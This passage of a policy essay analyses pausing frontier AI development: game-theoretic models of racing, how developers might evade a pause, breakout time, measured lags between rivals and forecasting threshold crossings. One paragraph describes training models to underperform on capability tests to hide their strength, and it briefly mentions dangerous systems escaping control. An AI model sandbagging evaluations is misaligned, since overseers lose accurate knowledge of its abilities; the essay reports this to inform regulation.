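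Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all were careful but each gains by being less careful than the rest. They list five conditions that help companies cooperate:

- high trust between developers;
- large shared gains if everyone cooperates;
- little loss for a company whose restraint the others don't return;
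- little gain for a company that exploits the restraint of others;
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

A pause by A alone does badly on the third and fourth conditions, because A loses its lead and B gains it. An order that also binds B fixes both problems without requiring A to trust B, but only for companies within the regulator's reach. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily.

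Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they concede may be false. Latecomers can free-ride on a pioneer's research. If that is true of AI, A loses little by stopping alone, and the case for stopping B depends on the danger of B's model rather than on A's need for protection.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a regulator. In their model, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's capabilities exceed safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

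Whether companies race or hold back depends on how large that risk is. If it is low, they won't keep to the pace of safety indefinitely. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by changing course. In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Slowing down reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit.

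Binding the follower would solve the leader's problem in that middle range, because A would no longer have to guess what B will do. An order could also hold companies back when the risk is low, but only with penalties, because each company would be better off breaking it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained outcome, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep pace with safety. This counts as safe in their model because the risk of disaster depends only on the most capable AI system in existence, so the follower adds no danger by catching up. In Gan's models, every developer carries its own risk. The case for forward-looking coverage depends mainly on which assumption is right. If a second dangerous system could also be stolen, be misused or escape control, the regulator has good reason to stop the follower before it catches up. If only the most capable system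 matters, the regulator could let the follower catch up and stop it there.

A companion model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers competing companies rather than countries. It compares three identical companies racing each other with the same companies under a common limit on research. When the companies race in the model, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common limit that is best for the companies extends this to 69 months and cuts the probability to 6%. A limit that can add at most 12 months cuts it to 47%, which is a fairer guide to what a temporary pause might do.

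If one company adopts the best limit alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The company also wouldn't keep to the limit, because each company would gain by speeding up again. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if it removes about 33 times as much risk as the companies would require if they decided together.

That result favours binding everyone, and it is the closest these models come to testing forward-looking coverage. But Gan's three companies start at the same level, so the model can't show how far behind a company must be before stopping it becomes pointless. The numbers are also illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

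When the race is between states, there may be no regulator able to bind the follower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest could drive them towards a moratorium. Its variables include the capability gap between the states and the size of the winner's advantage. Because the model has only two players, it leaves out a third developer that catches up while the first two wait, as C does in the running example.

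### Reasons not to report, and ways to evade

A leader that expects to stop alone has a reason not to report that its model has reached the threshold. In the running example, reporting turns A's 4-month lead into a 2-month deficit. A could avoid making that finding without lying, by postponing a test, testing the model before post-training is complete or reading its own threshold narrowly. Ayobami points out that Meta's framework required safeguards only when a model had every ability needed to carry out a threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. One company's test could therefore start a pause while a similar model at another company passed.

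If B has to stop too, A and B each lose half a year of progress when A reports, and A keeps its lead. This is a strong practical argument for forward-looking coverage, because a triggered pause is useless if nobody reports the trigger. But it also gives a leader more to gain from a false alarm, which Alaga and Schuett feared.

While A and B pause for 6 months, C keeps working and goes from 4 months behind B to 2 months ahead. B therefore has a lot to gain from appearing to be as far behind as C, and it can do this in several ways.

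If the order stops planned runs but spares those under way, B has reason to start its run as soon as it suspects that A is close to the threshold, even if the run isn't ready. Covering both kinds of run would remove most of that advantage. Some would remain because, as the AI Futures Project warns, companies expecting a training ban could generate training data beforehand and use it once the ban ends.

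B could also hide how good its models are by training them to underperform on tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of it. More simply, B could keep its strong models for internal use. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheating company build a bigger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their older model choose their level of safety once and can't punish anyone afterwards, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. A pause that companies must keep up for months is closer to Fudenberg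 and Koh's model, in which visibility helps sustain restraint.

Lastly, B could slow down just enough to fall outside the horizon. If B really delays its run so that it would cross the threshold in month 7, it escapes a 6-month pause, but the public still gets the 6 months, so a regulator has no reason to object. The problem is that B could file a late schedule, escape the order and then speed up. Regular reviews would catch some of this.

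Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In an example from Gan's paper on agreements between countries, a party's payoff is 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes racing. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. A domestic regulator could also impose fines, and if a fine reduced the cheat's payoff to zero, a 22% chance would be enough. Gan says some of the underlying values have no evidence behind them, so the example shows only that moderate detection can work if the penalty is large.

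### Breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to build a bomb once it stopped complying with an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep that time to at least a year. For an AI pause, breakout time is how long a developer that secretly resumed work would need to get from the permitted level to a gravely dangerous one.

Raising the threshold shortens the breakout time in two ways. The violator has less distance to cover, and it covers that distance faster, because stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. In Gan's model, research at the end of the 18-month path runs ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power. If the end of the path is the dangerous level, Gan's equations give the following breakout times at full speed:

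| Where the pause holds capability | Time to the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| At the start of the path | 18 months |
| A quarter of the way up the capability scale | About 7 months |
| Halfway | About 3 months |
| Three-quarters of the way | About 1 month |

A safe threshold can therefore still be too high, if a violator could go from there to danger before anyone noticed. The time a violator needs also shrinks as the pause continues, because chips accumulate. After a year's pause at the halfway point, a violator would need about a month and a half instead of 3 months. Gan makes the same point about a follower catching up with a paused leader, which takes 12 months at the start of a pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took 10 months to detect a breach would catch it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

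The time a covered follower needs to reach the threshold is its remaining lag. If the regulator stops B on the first day, B is 4 months from the threshold, so monitors have 4 months to notice a secret restart. If the regulator waits until month 2, they have 2 months. The regulator therefore has a reason to stop B early, even if its forecast of B's progress would be more accurate later.

Setting the threshold lower gives more time, but it halts work on models that aren't yet dangerous and, as Amodei argued about the 2023 proposals, gives safety researchers weaker models to learn from. The regulator could instead limit a violator's computing power. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so cutting a violator's chips by three-quarters would only halve its speed.

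## How quickly rivals have matched the leading model

The lags of 4, 8 and 12 months in the running example were invented. Several organisations have measured real lags, and their estimates range from a few weeks to about ten months, depending on which developers they compare and which tasks they test the models on.

### The leading American companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

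That figure describes models, but a regulator needs to know about companies, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. In Epoch's table, Google was the only company besides OpenAI to hold the lead for more than a day between August 2025 and June 2026. Its Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days. A better measure of lag is how long another company took to match the score of each new OpenAI model, which we can calculate from the same table.

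| OpenAI model | Score | Release | First rival to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 5 March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 23 April 2026 | None by mid-June; Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points on 9 June | Over 7 weeks |

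Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart therefore looks about right. He gave no data for it, and he had some reason to make the race sound close, because he was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice.

The scores are less precise than they look in the table. Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5's score of 161.0 has a confidence interval from 158.2 to 169.2. That interval is 11 points wide, about as much as the best score rose in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Developers can also optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which Epoch acknowledges can make some models look stronger than they are.

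Release dates can also misstate the lag, because a company may finish a model long before releasing it. If the leader holds a model back for three months and the follower releases its own at once, the follower looks three months closer than it is. A triggered pause would start from the leader's test result, which usually comes before release, so the lag that matters to the regulator could be longer than the one in the table.

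### Chinese and open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026.

How far rivals trail the leading model depends a lot on how the gap is measured. For example, several groups have measured GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares it with earlier closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured its hacking ability with two tests, described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months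 ago*. One is a set of 70 tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, at four levels of difficulty. The other uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must break into by itself.

| Yardstick | Closed model at a similar level | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's 70 cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
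| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to score higher | About 7 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 7 months |

AISI concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer scenarios. It is also unclear from these results whether a model failed because it was bad at hacking or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI didn't tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

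The gap may have stopped narrowing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, the best open model of November 2026, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index. That index differs from AISI's test, so the two figures don't show that the gap grew.

A lag in months gives a rough idea of the difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and one 7 months behind about 36% as long.

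Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that holds for Epoch's index, a 4-month lag could really be close to 8 months. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about 7 months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

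The best-known estimates of the lag for China as a whole are judgments, including the AI Futures Project's 4 to 8 months, or about a year if US developers halted. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In early 2025, The Decoder reported his judgment that DeepSeek's model came close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older.

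### A simulated attack, from the first model to finish it

The clearest example of a dangerous ability spreading from one developer to others comes from "The Last Ones", one of AISI's cyber ranges. It simulates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

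In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it, so OpenAI had been about a month behind. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, against 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview. As far as published results showed, no model from Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies had finished it.

By late July, four publicly available closed models had finished the attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* doesn't name them, so some may have come from Google or another American company. It also reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished once in ten attempts. The first Chinese model to finish was therefore about three months behind the first American one. GLM-5.2 completed only 11 of the 32 steps on average.

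If AISI's April finding had triggered a pause on Anthropic alone, OpenAI would have passed the same test within weeks, and Moonshot before a 6-month pause ended. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much less dependable than Mythos Preview, so whether it has matched that model depends on how often a model must succeed. On average, Kimi K3 stopped at step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure success rates precisely. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both had a true success rate of 45%, each would have about a 27% chance of succeeding 3 or fewer times out of ten and about a 26% chance of succeeding 6 or more times, so the apparent gap between them could easily be luck. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so a regulator relying on this test would quite often conclude that a developer like Moonshot hadn't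 crossed the threshold when it had.

### Who has reached the level OpenAI called Critical

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it classified the model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

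Nobody has publicly shown that another company has matched the leading model. The strongest independent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range that is harder than The Last Ones, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

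Google has the best claim to have caught up. On 28 October, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, it unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon and gave early access only to a group of cyber defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model* reports that Carbon beat Astra on almost every test, based on Google's figures. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2% on a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities and 54.8% on one for exploiting them, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

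These scores are suggestive, but a benchmark lead of a few points doesn't show that a model can break into a well-defended network on its own. Google's danger thresholds also differ from OpenAI's. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment couldn't rule out that Carbon's predecessor had reached several of Google's thresholds.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. Its Claude Mythos 5 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones, and Sol never solved Zero Energy, so Mythos 5 probably wouldn't have either. These results are only weak evidence about the models Anthropic has built since.

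### Why catching up is faster than leading

A follower knows that the result is possible and often has a rough idea of how the leader got it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months despite limited public information.

An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, spread faster. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, to four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it didn't fully catch up. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers, but they move both to and from the leading companies, which also read their rivals' papers.

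Epoch points out that a company that instantly knew how to reproduce a rival's new model would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Post-training an existing model can be quicker, but a company that matches a leader from scratch in seven or eight weeks was almost certainly training its model before the leader released its own. The first rivals to cross the threshold after a pause is triggered will therefore mostly be finishing runs already under way. A rule about planned runs matters most for developers roughly 3 to 12 months behind, who may not have started the run that would take them past the threshold.

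Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, estimate that the computing power needed to match an existing capability also falls quickly, by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Estimates of efficiency gains at the frontier are much lower. In early 2025, Amodei estimated that the cost of training falls by a factor of about 4 each year.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and no other disadvantage could match the leader's current level in about 10 months if the computing power needed to reach that level falls 16-fold a year, in under 7 months if it falls 60-fold, and in about 20 months if it falls only 4-fold. The faster rates fit the measured lags better. As a rough check, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5 on Epoch's index eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of the computing power by Epoch's estimates,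 which implies a fall of about 15-fold a year. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the agreement could be partly luck.

Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay close behind American ones and make up for their shortage of chips. Epoch thinks distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not ten-fold. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion.

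Small distilled models match the original less closely than larger ones do. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, while a larger model distilled from it scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

A rival could close the gap by stealing the leading model. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so a rival government might get a dangerous model almost as soon as its American developer did. Restricting the rival's planned training runs would not prevent this.

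Other factors help the leader stay ahead. Epoch thinks companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't compete at the frontier, however efficiently they use it, and it expects data-centre construction in America to widen the difference in the near term. Leaders can also use their own models for research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If followers sped up as much, a gap that used to take them six months to close would take three, and the older lag estimates would be too long. If only the leaders sped up, the followers would fall further behind.

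### How many developers each horizon would cover

The lags below are rough estimates from Epoch's table, which runs to June 2026. Each developer's lag is the time from when anyone else's model first reached a given score to when the developer's own best model reached it. OpenAI counts as the leader because it led the index in June.

| Developer | Best model by June 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 weeks |
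| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 7 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 4 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.3 Beta | At least 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 8 months |

A 3-month horizon would cover two followers, Google and Anthropic. A 6-month horizon would add Meta and Moonshot, and Alibaba falls right at the cutoff. A 12-month horizon would cover all eight followers. An American regulator could bind only the American companies, which means two followers at 3 months, three at 6 months and four at 12 months.

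The count for December could easily differ by one or two at the shorter horizons. Google has since released a model that it says leads the field, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among all laboratories in September. Moonshot looked much closer in July, when Kimi K3 came out a week after GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 wrote in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested it had caught up with the American frontier.

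Kimi K3 lagged much further behind in hacking than on general benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The leading US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's report suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as an explanation. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse to write such attacks, because their outputs would then contain no examples to learn from. A regulator relying on general benchmarks would probably have put Moonshot within 3 months of the leader, which would have been a wrongful inclusion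 where the danger is hacking.

General benchmarks can also misidentify the leader. In early September, days after OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Astra in second. Astra scored only 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, yet it solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did. A small gain on a general index can accompany a large gain in a dangerous ability, so a developer whose model trails by a few points may be one training run from the threshold.

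In the three months since 1 September, only Google has plausibly matched the Critical cyber level, and its match is unconfirmed. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, the first at Astra's level would appear between January and April 2027. Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits suggests it could take longer.

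## Forecasting which developers will reach the threshold next

Past lags show how long followers have usually taken to catch up, but to bind a particular company, a regulator has to forecast that company's next model. It could start with the company's test scores, which give a rough date for reaching the threshold, and then adjust the date as it learns about the company's chips, training plans and unfinished models.

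| Signal | What it helps a regulator forecast | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Current score and recent rate of gain | When the company will reach the leader's level if its pace holds | Anyone, for released models; only the company, for the rest |
| Chips, data-centre power and contracts | The largest run the company could attempt, and roughly when | Chip makers, cloud and power companies, and the company |
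| Filed training plans | The dates, size and expected ability of a particular run | The company, and the regulator once it has the filing |
| Scaling laws | How good a model of a given size will be | Each company for its own methods; outside researchers in rough form |
| Tests on checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training | How far a run has already got | The company, and any tester it lets in |
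| Reports from evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models and changes of pace | The evaluators |

### From test scores to a probability

The running example, with illustrative numbers, can show how a regulator would turn scores into probabilities. Suppose the four developers have scores on an index like Epoch's, and the threshold is A's score on the day the pause begins. B is 5 points below it, C is 10 and D is 15. Each gains 15 points a year, about as fast as the best score on Epoch's index has risen recently.

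At that pace, B needs 4 months to close its gap, C needs 8 and D needs 12. The regulator treats these as medians, so it assumes each developer is as likely to reach the threshold before its date as after it.

Next, the regulator has to decide how wrong the dates could be. A lognormal distribution suits arrival times because it makes taking more than twice the median time as likely as taking less than half of it. If its spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the arrival time) is 0.5, the true time will be within a factor of 1.65 (e^0.5) of the median about two times in three. For B, that range is 2.4 to 6.6 months.

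If a developer's median forecast time to reach the threshold is m months, its chance of reaching it within 6 months is Φ(ln(6/m)/0.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Developer | Gap | Median m | ln(6/m) | Divided by 0.5 | Chance of crossing within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 points | 4 months | 0.41 | 0.81 | 79% |
| C | 10 points | 8 months | −0.29 | −0.58 | 28% |
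| D | 15 points | 12 months | −0.69 | −1.39 | 8% |

If the regulator halts only B, there is about a one-in-five chance that B would not have crossed the threshold even without the halt, and more than a one-in-four chance that C will cross it.

If the pace doubles to 30 points a year, the medians fall to 2, 4 and 6 months, and the chances rise to 99%, 79% and 50%. A regulator that thought the pace was equally likely to double or stay the same would average the two results, giving C a 54% chance and D a 29% chance. A change of pace would probably affect every developer at once, so a regulator that underestimated it could be wrong about both C and D.

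Suppose one follower, C, finds a better training method and suddenly gains 5 points. This puts C where B was and raises its chance of crossing the threshold from 28% to 79%. The regulator usually won't know about the jump beforehand. If it estimates at the start of the pause that C has a one-in-five chance of making such a jump, C's chance of crossing is 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 28%, or about 38%.

The starting scores may also be wrong, since the confidence intervals on Epoch's index are several points wide. If B's score were off by only 3 points, its real gap could be 2 points or 8, and its chance of crossing could be over 99% or about 45%.

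The pace of progress is even harder to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 times when it included every developer's models, and estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis.

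These choices change the forecast a lot. If progress at C had sped up from 15 points a year by a factor of 1.9, METR's main figure, C's chance of crossing the threshold within 6 months would be 76%. With a factor of 1.4 it would be 54%, and across METR's full range it would be between 35% and 94%.

Public scores also lag behind the models a company has internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made one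 big step with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

An index may also not track the ability the regulator cares about. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that each 5-point gain on Epoch's index corresponds to a doubling in the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time on METR's test. At 15 points a year, that length doubles every 4 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's test since late 2024. By Naam's rule, B in the example could handle tasks half as long as A could, C a quarter as long and D an eighth.

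Naam argues that the index greatly overstates the length of task that models can complete in real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the index are 33 and 41 times as long. By the same rule of thumb, a 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress. The exact ratio is uncertain because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but a forecast based on an index could be more than a year early if the threshold concerned real research. This would matter less if the regulator defined the threshold by a benchmark or a cyber range, since the index is based on the same kind of test.

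### Chips and power

A company has to arrange the chips and electricity for a large training run well in advance, and these arrangements leave traces outside the company. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, notes that satellite images often show how a data centre gets its power, such as from on-site gas turbines. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, suggested that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and ask how they plan to use it.

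Data on chips is most useful for ruling developers out. If Epoch is right that a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't compete at the frontier, a regulator can ignore most of the world's AI companies. The data is much less useful for predicting which of the well-equipped companies will cross the threshold next, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or train a model.

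Belfield argues that a one-gigawatt cluster is too big to be the best way of serving customers, so it almost certainly exists for a frontier training run. That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing power to generate attempts for the developer to grade. This work resembles serving customers and has less need for one enormous cluster than pre-training does. The AI Futures Project suggests having companies tell trusted third parties how they divide their computing power. It also mentions network taps in data centres that would let auditors check this, though the taps could expose users' data.

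Based on its work at Anthropic, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If METR is right, two companies with the same chips could improve at very different speeds, depending on how much their own models help them, and a regulator watching only chips might miss the difference. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, partly disagree, finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

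### Filed training plans

Belfield's paper is the most detailed proposal for what companies should disclose before they train a model. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to share with governments whatever was too sensitive to publish. Belfield proposes that they disclose the following before a frontier run:

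- when they expect training to start and end;
- how much computing power they expect to use;
- what the pre-training data contains, such as biological sequences;
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it will approach any risk threshold;
- how they will monitor progress and danger during training;
- where the cluster is, who owns it, how it gets its power and how much computing power it has;
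- what they are doing about security;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

A regulator would most want to know the expected capability, which is also the easiest item to misstate. Belfield proposes comparing it with the dates, computing power and data. Scaling laws imply that these should be roughly in proportion, so a mismatch would prompt questions. For example, B might file a plan to use 100,000 chips for 90 days but report only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By the EU's estimation method, those chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, more than five times as many. B may intend to use most of the chips for something else, or it may have misreported the run, and the regulator can ask which.

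Belfield thinks the filing would take companies little work, because they already have all the information and planning a frontier run is much harder than describing it. The stronger objection is that competitors could learn a company's release dates, costs and data sources. Belfield would give the most sensitive items only to governments. Security details also need protecting, because a full description could help an attacker find weaknesses. A company could state publicly that its security was adequate and give the details to the government.

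A forecast based on a company's filing depends on the accuracy of the company's own expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions and found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18. But they made those predictions in public, where optimism helps a company attract money and staff. If a high forecast could stop a company's training run, the company would have a reason to file a low one. The regulator could compare each filing with the finished model and trust a company less if its models repeatedly exceeded its forecasts.

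Belfield's list also fits pre-training better than later training. The only data it covers is pre-training data, so a regulator would also need to ask about later reinforcement learning and the tasks the company used for it. A large set of hacking exercises, for example, would be a good indication of what the model will be able to do. Toner and Fist add that companies may change how they count computing power to stay below a reporting threshold. They compare this to people who split bank transactions into pieces of less than $10,000 to avoid reporting rules. An AI company could do the equivalent by describing one long run as several short ones.

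### Scaling laws and what reinforcement learning did to them

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it. They are equations fitted to past training runs. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that companies could use these laws to forecast a model's performance before spending heavily on it, and that loss corresponds reasonably well to practical ability on many tasks. A regulator that knew the size of a planned run could make a similar forecast.

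Forecasting a particular ability is less reliable than forecasting loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes performance as following computing power "with occasional surprising leaps". In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times the computing power. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for an average over many tasks and about 18 for single tasks. A capability threshold often concerns one ability, such as writing working attacks on software, so a regulator's errors would probably be closer to 18 points.

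Caputo mainly argues that computing power is becoming a weaker predictor of capability as companies rely less on pre-training. Two models of the same size can now differ greatly because one had much more reinforcement learning or spends longer reasoning about each answer. For example, Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about half a year earlier, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 is still more capable, so a regulator that ranked the two by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

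In early 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, Caputo thought pre-training might be reaching its limit. So far it hasn't, and Todd counts it among four sources of progress that have all kept working, along with reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for AI agents. A regulator therefore can't ignore pre-training compute, but it would also need a separate estimate for each of the other three sources, and outsiders know much less about how those scale.

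If pre-training did reach a limit, Caputo expects more companies to catch up to it and compete on new methods, so the regulator would have to watch more of them. To help with sudden jumps, the regulator could track methods as well as companies, because there are fewer ways to improve a model than companies trying to do so. If A crossed the threshold thanks to a new kind of reinforcement learning, the regulator could ask each follower whether it was using the same method, and raise its forecast for any that was. Caputo also thinks automated research could eventually make progress predictable again, if companies could use computing power to produce new ideas at a steady rate.

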